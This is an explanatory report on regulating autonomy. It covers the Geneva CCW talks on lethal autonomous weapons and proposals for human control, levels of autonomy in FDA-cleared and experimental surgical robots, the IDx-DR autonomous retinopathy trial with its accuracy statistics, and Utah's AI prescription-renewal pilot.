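The Pentagon's directive binds only the US military, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. For more than a decade, governments have also met in Geneva to discuss limits that would apply to every army. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the treaty's protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, but none covers autonomous weapons. The law of war still applies to autonomous weapons, so armed forces must tell civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. States disagree about whether these weapons also need their own rules.

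### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

Under the main proposal, states would ban autonomous weapons that people can't adequately control or whose effects they can't foresee. They would allow the rest, but limit their targets, area and duration of use, and require supervision. The ban would apply to the drone that searches ten square kilometres for armoured vehicles if its commander couldn't foresee what it would attack. Otherwise an army could use it, perhaps only against tanks, for one hour, inside a marked area, and with an operator able to call it off.

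The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants the ban to cover every autonomous weapon that targets people, as well as those that people can't meaningfully control. So does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to outlaw any autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. This would make a gun that fires at anyone moving inside a fenced zone illegal, no matter how well it worked.

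The ICRC gives three reasons. It can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them. Better technology could weaken the argument about surrender, if a machine learned to recognise it reliably, but would not reduce the other two dangers. A weapon that recognised people better would probably be more attractive to criminals.

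For the weapons that remain legal, the ICRC wants to restrict targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus changes status with its use. It can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a drone strikes it.

Both of the ICRC's additions depend on what a weapon attacks, so a reviewer could apply them without measuring how much control anyone has. They are also blunt, because a ban on targeting people would still allow an attack on a crewed tank and would rule out a weapon that attacked people more accurately than soldiers do.

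### What the experts agreed

A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus. The elements aren't binding, and the group had to write them without deciding whether they would end up in a treaty.

The group settled on a definition, which earlier talks had failed to do. A weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system if it can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that the definition is "framed in terms of capability", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group didn't adopt proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. This closes the gap left by the word "intended" in the Pentagon's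 directive. A drone with a search-and-attack mode would fall under the Geneva definition even if its army planned never to switch that mode on.

The definition uses the word "capability", but like the Pentagon's, it depends on whether a weapon has this function, not on how well the weapon performs. Under both the chair's account and the directive, people have chosen the targets themselves only if they pick out a particular formation of vehicles, not just a type of tank.

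The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from 18 December 2025, shows the three kinds of conditions the experts were working on.

| Kind of condition | What the December draft required or recommended | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Users can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects; the weapon isn't inherently indiscriminate; realistic tests show what it can and can't do | How predictable or accurate it must be |
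| Control | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks; no significant change to the mission without a person; a way to deactivate the weapon in time or have it disable itself | The size of any limit |
| Accountability | People and states remain responsible; a human chain of command; investigation of possible violations | Who answers for which kind of failure |

A weapon's predictability, like the share of its targets who are civilians, depends on where an army uses it, so testers can't certify a weapon as predictable for all circumstances. The draft accordingly banned the use of weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit "in the circumstances of their use".

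The draft's bans were firmer than its provisions on human control. It prohibited weapons that can't comply with the law of war, though using such a weapon is already illegal. It stated that human judgement and control are "needed", but introduced the practical measures with "should". The ICRC wanted its additions included partly so that the text would do more than restate existing law.

The final elements kept the same broad structure, as the chair described it to a preparatory meeting later in September. They cover the definition, the prohibitions, human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. But some of the detail had gone. In the transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs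 had disappeared. France listed four subjects that were missing and needed more work:

- legal reviews of modified weapons
- limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission
- the technical features of tests
- the practical side of accountability

These omissions matter because agreement on the missing subjects would let states check whether the principles are being followed. For example, a rule that people must understand a weapon's likely effects is hard to apply if states haven't agreed how to test the weapon or whether a software update requires another review.

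States also interpreted the agreed wording differently. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human control in practice, while Italy thought the elements contained concrete measures for it. Türkiye declared that "must" in the text only reflected states' existing obligations. It read the references to control and human judgement as setting no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control of a weapon.

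### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. It gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". According to Anews, the group can recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

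Many states had wanted more. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that had declared themselves ready by August to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 members of the CCW. That is just over half of the CCW's membership. A year earlier, 42 states had made a similar declaration, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

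Support is wider in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, first voted on the subject in 2023. The United Nations recorded 164 states in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining. Russia and India were among those against, and China, Israel and Türkiye were among those abstaining. The full Assembly adopted its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, by the ICRC's count. The wording of the resolutions has changed from year to year, so the totals don't measure support for one proposal. The votes also don't decide anything in Geneva, where a single state can block an agreement.

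Russia opposes new rules. At the preparatory meeting its delegate argued that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce humanitarian harm. Russia accepts the need for human control but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks during the conference to prevent stricter limits.

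The United States also opposed a binding agreement. In September it had asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and with subgroups for legal and technical questions. Its delegate said that states still had to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes both countries' opposition to a desire to develop such weapons with fewer restrictions.

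Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations immediately. Brazil's ambassador argued that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Austria feared that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way, and it expected another round of discussion to achieve nothing. Panama doubted that it was worth paying for a group that repeated the debates of the past ten years.

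Campaigners wanted negotiations limited to one year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued that the experts had already identified the elements of a treaty, and that armies would come to depend on these weapons if governments waited. After the conference, Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC, which had already described the experts' draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations, regretted a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, considered the outcome a significant achievement because a binding treaty remains possible.

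The American request for more time is hard to dismiss, since the September text left out reviews of modified weapons and details of testing. But the request also weakens Russia's case that existing law is enough. If governments can't yet agree on how that law applies to a weapon that selects its own targets, a commander can't be expected to know. More meetings could clarify the law without a treaty, but a state that disliked the result could ignore it.

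Supporters of a treaty must also decide where to negotiate it. South Korea wants every major military power in the process, and South Africa, which favours negotiations, warned against moving them outside the CCW. A treaty without Russia and the United States would leave two leading developers of these weapons free to continue, but one that both accept may contain little beyond the law they already recognise.

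### Why human control has no number

Campaigners usually demand "meaningful human control". The December draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", whose meaning delegations had argued over in September 2025. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has measurable criteria for "meaningful" control when events move fast or many machines act together. It makes much the same complaint about the "appropriate" human judgement that the Pentagon requires.

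A treaty could require that the operator have at least 30 seconds to stop each attack. A ship's crew might have less time than that to shoot down an incoming missile, so the rule would forbid a defence that endangers few civilians. Over a town, an operator could have the full 30 seconds and still see only a blurred figure that the drone has labelled a fighter. If one operator supervised 20 drones that all found targets in the same minute, giving each one 30 seconds of attention would take ten minutes.

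Control depends on time, information, workload and the authority to refuse. Plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another, so a single number would hide the shortage. A number would also be politically difficult, because it would take away the freedom that Russia wants to keep and create the new standard that Türkiye rejects. Vague wording made it easier for both to join the consensus.

Some parts of control are easy to count, however. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) describes how the experts had already agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The December draft added the number of attacks. If a drone can make only three attacks before a person must authorise more, it can make at most three wrong attacks before then, whatever its error rate. A thousand such drones could still make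 3,000 wrong attacks, so the limit would have to apply to the whole operation. Other governments would also struggle to check a limit that exists only in software. Even so, states could agree on numerical limits without first agreeing on what "meaningful" means.

### Behaviour and graded risk

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose two criteria for deciding which military systems need extra oversight. The system must depend on machine learning that brings risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain. It must also contribute to decisions on lethal force with some degree of autonomy. A system that only gives advice under human oversight can still meet this second criterion.

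These criteria cover different weapons from the Geneva definition. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s, flies towards enemy radars by itself. It seems to fit the Geneva definition, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues would leave it out because its simple tracking is predictable. Software that recommends targets to officers meets their criteria but falls outside the Geneva definition because people carry out the attack. Covering such software is an advantage of their proposal, since officers under time pressure may accept a faulty recommendation.

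Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the criteria "behavior-based", which is only partly accurate, because whether a system needs machine learning depends on how engineers built it. Behaviour matters more in the tests they recommend, which include performance on specific tasks, stress tests in changed surroundings and monitoring after deployment. For example, a weapon tested only in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics even if its training data included tropical scenes.

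Simmons-Edler and colleagues would leave the standards to a voluntary consortium of states, because a fixed treaty would soon be out of date. Each government would test its own weapons, which protects military secrets but makes every government the judge of its own systems. A state could also stay out. The consortium would suit the technical details of testing better than a ban would. For the clearest dangers, Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves want prohibitions, including one on AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons.

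In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out that predictability is a matter of degree, so the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons needs a cutoff. They propose assessing the hazard from the weapon, the people and things exposed to it, how vulnerable those are, and the safeguards in place. A long-range drone would therefore get a worse rating near a town than over open sea.

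Blanchard and colleagues then combine likelihood and severity in a table, with likelihood in steps of 20 percentage points and four grades of risk from negligible to extreme. Major harm is a low risk if its likelihood is under 20%, and a high risk from 20% to 60%. The table would therefore rate a weapon with a one-in-ten chance of causing major harm as low-risk, which is far more lenient than the limits for US aircraft. They present the table as a first illustration, and no regulator should adopt its bands as they are.

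Their treatment of weak evidence is more useful. If little is known about how often a weapon fails, assessors can raise a likelihood from the lowest band to the next one up. A weapon that could cause major harm would then move from low risk to high risk until better tests existed, which would give armies a reason to test thoroughly.

The last step is to decide how much risk is tolerable. Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from legal theory:

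(interference with a principle × weight of the principle) ÷ (importance of the military interest × weight of that interest)

A higher result favours protecting the principle, such as the duty to spare civilians. Suppose the two weights are equal and cancel out. If a weapon's interference with the principle scores 4 and the military interest scores 2, the result is 4 divided by 2, or 2. If the army persuades the assessors that its need is urgent enough to score 4 as well, the result falls to 1, although the danger to civilians is the same.

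Blanchard and colleagues decline to supply real values because states don't agree on the risks and any figures could look arbitrary. They want a forum of governments, armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to decide what is tolerable, but admit that it is hard to say who belongs to a global community. Two governments can use the formula to find where they disagree, but not to work out which score is right. The expert group could make better use of the rule on weak evidence and of tests in changed surroundings, since it could write both into an instrument by 2028 without putting a number on human control.

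## Levels of autonomy in surgical robots

The Geneva talks produced a definition of an autonomous weapon but no scale of autonomy, whereas medical robots have had a scale for almost a decade. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) noted in *Medical robotics* that cars had defined levels of automation and medical robots had none, and proposed six levels to start a discussion.

| Level | Division of work | Surgical example |
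|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's movements | Remote-controlled surgery, even if the robot scales the movements down |
| 1: Robot assistance | The surgeon has continuous control, and the robot guides or restrains | Keeping an instrument out of a forbidden area |
| 2: Task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task and monitors the robot doing it | Sewing a wound where the surgeon has indicated |
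| 3: Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes strategies, and the surgeon chooses or approves one | Cutting bone to fit an implant, on a plan from the robot's software |
| 4: High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates while a senior surgeon supervises |
| 5: Full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A "robotic surgeon" that can do everything a general surgeon does |

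Yang and colleagues illustrate level 3 with a prosthetic leg. The bone-cutting example of level 3 comes from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024). In 2017 Yang and colleagues thought some medical devices had already reached level 3, and they called level 5 science fiction.

### A device that practises medicine

Yang and colleagues argue that a robot at level 5, and "possibly Level 4", is practising medicine as well as being a medical device. They write that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices but leaves the practice of medicine to medical societies.

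If a gallbladder turns out to be badly inflamed, one surgeon might continue through the small incisions and another might switch to open surgery. The FDA checks the instruments but doesn't tell surgeons which option to choose. If a robot made the choice, that decision could go unchecked, because the FDA checks devices and the medical profession checks doctors.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the FDA certify that the robot's design is safe and that the medical establishment license the robot, as it does human surgeons. The FDA would then assess whether the arm moves accurately, and the medical establishment would assess the robot's decisions about whether and where to cut. But licensing relies on a surgeon who passes the examination continuing to work in much the same way, whereas a software update could change every copy of a robot overnight. The licensing body would have to re-examine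 the robot after each substantial update, and a company would have to take responsibility for the robot's mistakes.

It is unclear whether a level 4 robot practises medicine. Yang and colleagues write that at levels 1 to 4 the doctor is still largely in control and the robot essentially does what the doctor commands, which would mean that only the doctor practises medicine. But they also compare the level 4 robot to a resident, which suggests that the robot does too, since a human resident practises medicine even under supervision.

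The same question arises at Level 3 if surgeons approve the robot's plans without examining them. It is more pressing for software that prescribes drugs, because such software doesn't need an expert surgeon's dexterity.

### What the FDA has cleared

Lee and colleagues searched FDA records from 2015 to 2023 and found 49 surgical robots. They graded each one by the highest level of autonomy it could reach, on a scale adapted from Yang and colleagues.

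| Level | Robots | Share | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 86% | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6% | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% | None |

Of the three robots at level 3, one mills bone for knee and hip implants, one takes samples from the prostate and one extracts hair follicles for transplants. Surgeons use the da Vinci to remove whole organs, but it copies their movements and so belongs at level 1. The hair-transplant robot therefore ranks two levels above the da Vinci, which works beside major blood vessels. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure.

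All 49 robots are in Class II, the FDA's category for moderate risk, so a higher level of autonomy did not put any of them in a higher class. This finding is limited because Lee and colleagues set out to study Class II robots. They searched a general device register and the databases for two routes to market, but not the database of premarket approvals. Premarket approval is the strictest route, and high-risk Class III devices usually take it.

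Forty-four of the robots reached the market by the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The other five reached it by the De Novo route, which is for devices with no such predecessor. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep" on the 510(k) route. If the FDA compares each new robot only with the previous one, many small changes can add up to a robot that is no longer substantially equivalent to the first.

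The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. The seven robots that Lee and colleagues placed at levels 2 and 3 don't fit that description. Their safety depends on the surgeon reviewing what the robot is about to do. Lee and colleagues doubt that this review will be enough at higher levels.

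Some experts expect the FDA to put robots at levels 4 and 5 in Class III, which would make them expensive to bring to market. Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which the average device cost about $31 million to bring to market by the 510(k) route and $94 million by premarket approval. A company would then have a strong reason to argue that its robot was only at level 3.

Experts disagree about which level some surgical robots belong to. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) places robotic bone milling at level 4 because the robot cuts the bone by itself, under supervision. Lee and colleagues place it at level 3 because the surgeon approves the plan beforehand, and level 3 fits Yang and colleagues' definitions better. Lee and colleagues also place remote-controlled robots at level 1, while Yang and colleagues place them at level 0. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal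 Surgery* (2026) likewise classes most commercial systems as level 0. A law that applied from level 4 upwards would need its own definitions, because experts could otherwise disagree about whether it covered the bone-milling robot.

No newer count seems to have replaced the one by Lee and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) still uses their percentages, although the robots on the market may have changed since their search ended in December 2023.

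### Eight gallbladders outside the body

Research systems have operated with more autonomy than the robots on sale. In *SRT-H*, a team from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford and the company Optosurgical had a da Vinci robot operate by itself on eight pig gallbladders that were new to it (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The gallbladders were ex vivo, meaning outside the animal's body, and the robot succeeded on all eight.

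In *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, two AI models control the robot. One, the planner, processes recent camera images every three seconds and writes an instruction such as "place second clip on left tube". If something has gone wrong, it writes a correction instead, such as "move right arm to the right". The other model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. Both models learned from about 17 hours of recordings of people operating the robot on 34 other specimens.

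The robot completed all 17 steps of clipping and cutting on each gallbladder. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. In one case the clip applier moved to clip both tubes, and the planner redirected it to one. The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed after a wrong correction, presumably because it could try again three seconds later.

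People gave limited help, loading clips and changing tools. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. Neither clipped or cut anything in that comparison, because the researchers had modified the instruments so that both could work on the same tissue.

Eight successes are too few to show that the robot is safe. A robot that failed in one operation out of ten would still have a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight (0.9⁸). American surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so the same failure rate would mean 70,000 failures a year. Long procedures are also hard because every step has to work. If each of the 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time, the whole procedure would succeed only 84% of the time.

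Tissue outside the body doesn't bleed or move with breathing, and it rarely blocks the robot's view. The team used red dye to imitate blood, but this tested only whether the robot could recognise stained tissue, not whether it could stop a haemorrhage. ZME Science reports that the cameras on the robot's wrists are too bulky for the small openings of keyhole surgery. The phrase "full operation" in that article's title is an exaggeration, since clipping and cutting are only one phase of removing a gallbladder.

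Kim and colleagues describe their result more modestly, as "step-level autonomy". On Yang and colleagues' scale it is probably level 2, because a person starts a defined task and the robot carries it out. But the scale puts a robot that decides how to recover from a mistake at the same level as one that sews along a marked line, although the first has more discretion. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could take over.

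### Live animals

Several teams have since tried autonomous surgery in living animals, and an older robot, STAR, had already joined sections of bowel in four pigs. STAR placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* (2026). CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025) reports live-animal trials of a robot that holds tissue aside, picks up gauze and clips blood vessels. The robot learned these tasks entirely in a simulator.

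In December 2025, a Chinese company's robot, Toumai, performed nearly all of an operation on a live pig, including clamping and cutting the bile duct. It completed 88% of the steps on the first attempt and corrected the rest, according to Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026). The report doesn't identify the steps that needed correction. This matters because a wrong cut to a duct, unlike a failed attempt to hold tissue, may do harm that a second attempt can't undo.

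*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that removed the appendix from live rabbits. The researchers fixed sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. They trained an AI model on the recordings and used it to control two robot arms that operated on four more rabbits, cutting with an electric current. The robot completed three of the four operations.

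The team had intended a second program to recognise from the video which stage the operation had reached: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. That program failed with the camera used on the live animals, so the surgeon chose each stage by pressing a key, and the robot made the movements. The robot couldn't switch on the current until it had met five conditions, one of which was a safety lock controlled by the operator. The system worked at level 2, and Yee and colleagues don't claim full autonomy.

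A robot's appearance is weak evidence of its level of autonomy. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from two live pigs. A senior surgeon controlled them from a console throughout, so they operated at level 0.

None of these research systems appears to have operated on a person. In January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* noted a lack of clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI. Bone-milling robots are used on patients, but their task is easier in one respect, because bone keeps its shape and a plan made from a scan still fits when the operation begins. Soft tissue moves whenever the patient breathes or the robot touches it.

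### One operation at five levels

A future robot might have a different level of autonomy at each step of an operation. The example below follows the usual order for removing a gallbladder and grades each step on Yang and colleagues' scale.

| Step | What the robot does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the gallbladder back | Copies the surgeon's movements | 0 |
| Clear tissue from around the duct and artery | Resists if the surgeon steers towards the main bile duct | 1 |
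| Confirm what to cut | Proposes where to place the clips, for the surgeon to approve | 3 |
| Clip and cut | Does both once the surgeon starts it | 2 |
| Free the gallbladder from the liver | Decides where to cut and how to deal with bleeding, while the surgeon supervises | 4 |

The average is level 2, which would hide the step where the robot makes medical decisions. The manufacturer could also easily lower the average to 1 by listing five more steps at level 0, without changing the robot. Lee and colleagues' rule takes the highest level, which is 4. This is the right rule for deciding whether a robot practises medicine, because a single clinical decision is enough.

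The robot's highest level of autonomy is a poor guide to how strictly to test it. Clipping is graded level 2, but clipping the main bile duct by mistake could injure the patient permanently. If the manufacturer removed the level 4 function, the robot's overall grade would drop to level 3, but clipping would remain just as dangerous. A regulator should therefore grade each step separately and demand the strongest evidence where the robot acts with little supervision and an error would do lasting harm.

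A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, offers a way to describe each step without reducing it to a single number. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) explains that the report considers four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In the rabbit operations, the surgeon selected each stage and the robot executed it. If the program for recognising stages had worked, the robot would have done both, with the same arms and instruments. A software update that repaired that program would therefore need a new review, even if it left the robot's movements unchanged.

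## AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor

Surgical robots on sale still depend on a surgeon, but some diagnostic software already works without a doctor. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye without a specialist having to look at them. Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage caused by diabetes, and is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. The maker, IDx, had discussed minimum scores with the FDA before the results came in, so the case is an example of how a capability threshold can work in medicine.

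### A minimum score set before the trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the FDA's decision. In the first half of 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and then took two pictures of each eye. If the pictures were too poor, the software prompted staff to retake them. Otherwise it reported within seconds whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy, the point at which a specialist should examine the eye.

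Expert photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same patients. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images without knowing the program's answers, and the majority grade was taken as correct. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it and the results until the trial ended.

To meet the preset minimums, the program had to flag at least 85% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5% of the other patients (specificity). Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the program flagged 173 of them. After statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

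IDx-DR's true sensitivity could be below 85%, because the margin of error ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. Formally, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which it did. A law requiring 85% sensitivity would have to specify whether the measured score or the lower end of its margin of error must reach 85%, since IDx-DR would meet only the first requirement.

An almost identical version of the program had found 97% of cases in a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop in the clinic partly to beginners taking the photographs and partly to a stricter comparison, since the Wisconsin readers could see more of the retina than the program could. A regulator that had set its threshold on laboratory images would have approved a program that missed 3% of cases in those images but 13% in the clinic.

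The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the program to adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and to one model of camera. It also sets "special controls", conditions that apply to every later device of the same type. Makers must test the software in the conditions where clinics will use it and measure how much the results vary between operators and cameras. They must train users and warn them that the software doesn't screen for other diseases. They also need a protocol that specifies what level of technical change could affect safety or effectiveness. IDx must go back to the FDA for any change that reaches that level.

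The special controls set no minimum score. The 85% minimum applied to IDx's trial, and later makers must only report their programs' sensitivity. The FDA can therefore demand more of a program for a disease that progresses faster, but patients can't learn from the regulation how good such a program has to be.

Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx) accepts liability for the program's performance, according to *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary that gives the company's view. *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use* reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, recommends that developers of autonomous AI accept this liability and insure themselves. Few developers seem to do so, since *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the company's arrangement exceptional. The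 arrangement gives an injured patient an identifiable company to hold responsible, although it presumably wouldn't cover a clinic that forgot to pass on a result.

### The same score in 1,000 patients

Suppose clinics use IDx-DR to screen 1,000 people with diabetes, and 100 of them (10%) have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's sensitivity and specificity, the results would be roughly these:

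| | Has the disease | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the patient | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| Program clears the patient | 13 | 816 | 829 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 87 of the 171 positive results (51%) are right. In the trial, 73% were right, because about 24% of the patients had the disease. The practices had deliberately recruited extra patients with badly controlled diabetes to have enough cases to study. The program detects and rules out the disease equally well in both groups, but a patient who hears that it is "about 90% accurate" would badly misjudge what a positive result means.

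A positive result leads to an examination by an eye specialist, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The 84 healthy people lose some time and may worry until the appointment. If a positive result led straight to laser treatment, a program that was wrong about half of the people it flagged would be unacceptable.

The 13 missed patients are the greater concern. The FDA's main reassurance is that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what the first one missed. But if a patient's eye hasn't changed, a program that misses the disease this year will probably miss it again next year. In a separate study, staff photographed 24 people ten times each, and the program gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. A second test would find 11 of the 13 missed patients only if misses were random. Repeat screening helps mainly because the disease gets worse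 and becomes easier to detect. In the trial, the program found 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs were graded as showing sight-threatening retinopathy.

The FDA also notes that clinics still advise patients to see an eye specialist as usual, and that the specialist may catch a missed case. This is less reassuring, because fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended, which is the reason for putting the test in primary care. The patients who gain most from the program are therefore the least likely to see the specialist. Some may also decide after a negative result that they can skip the specialist, who would have checked for glaucoma as well.

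Even so, the program compares well with what would happen without it. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, eye doctors found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. If half of the 100 people with the disease saw a doctor who found 73%, about 37 would learn they had it, compared with 87 with the program. Those 87 still have to see a specialist to get treatment, so the program's advantage depends on how many do.

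Other companies have followed IDx into eye screening. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three trials of their company's program in more than 1,200 patients. According to *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, European regulators have approved ChestLink, which writes reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

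### How regulators grade medical software

Regulators decide how much evidence to demand partly by grading what the software is for. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group that includes the FDA, published a scheme for this in 2014. It assigns grades up to IV, the highest, based on how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's output plays in care.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output guides the next step in care | Output only informs |
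|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

These levels describe a program's impact, so changing the doctor's role can move it to a different cell, but making it more accurate doesn't. Retinopathy can blind people, so it is at least a serious condition. A program that makes the diagnosis itself would be grade III, or grade II if it only helped an ophthalmologist make one. IDx-DR is still hard to place because the FDA's label calls its result a "screening diagnosis", which could fit either column.

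The scheme isn't binding, and national rules differ from it. The European Union's medical device regulation classifies software mainly by the worst harm that a wrong decision could cause. Software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if a decision based on that information could seriously harm the patient's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The rule applies whether or not a doctor reviews the information first.

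US law gives the doctor's role more weight. Since 2016 it has exempted some software from regulation as a medical device if it makes recommendations to health professionals who can independently review the reasons for them. The exemption assumes that the professionals do review those reasons. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, and neither would a program that sends its decision straight to a patient or a pharmacy.

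The FDA put IDx-DR in Class II, like all the surgical robots in Lee and colleagues' count. It reasoned that errors in eye screening have limited consequences and that the special controls keep the risks down. That argument wouldn't apply to a program with the same sensitivity that looked for heart attacks, because those patients can't wait a year for another test.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

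In January 2026 Utah began a pilot that extends the use of AI from diagnosis to treatment. In the pilot, an AI system from Doctronic, a New York company, renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A patient proves their identity and names the drug. The system checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers the case to a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) reports a fee of $4 per renewal.

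The pilot started with 190 common drugs. Fortune (2026) reports that it excludes injectables and drugs for pain and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The system can't start a new treatment or change an existing one. Pharmacists can see which renewals come from the AI and refer any of them to a Doctronic doctor, according to Healthesystems.

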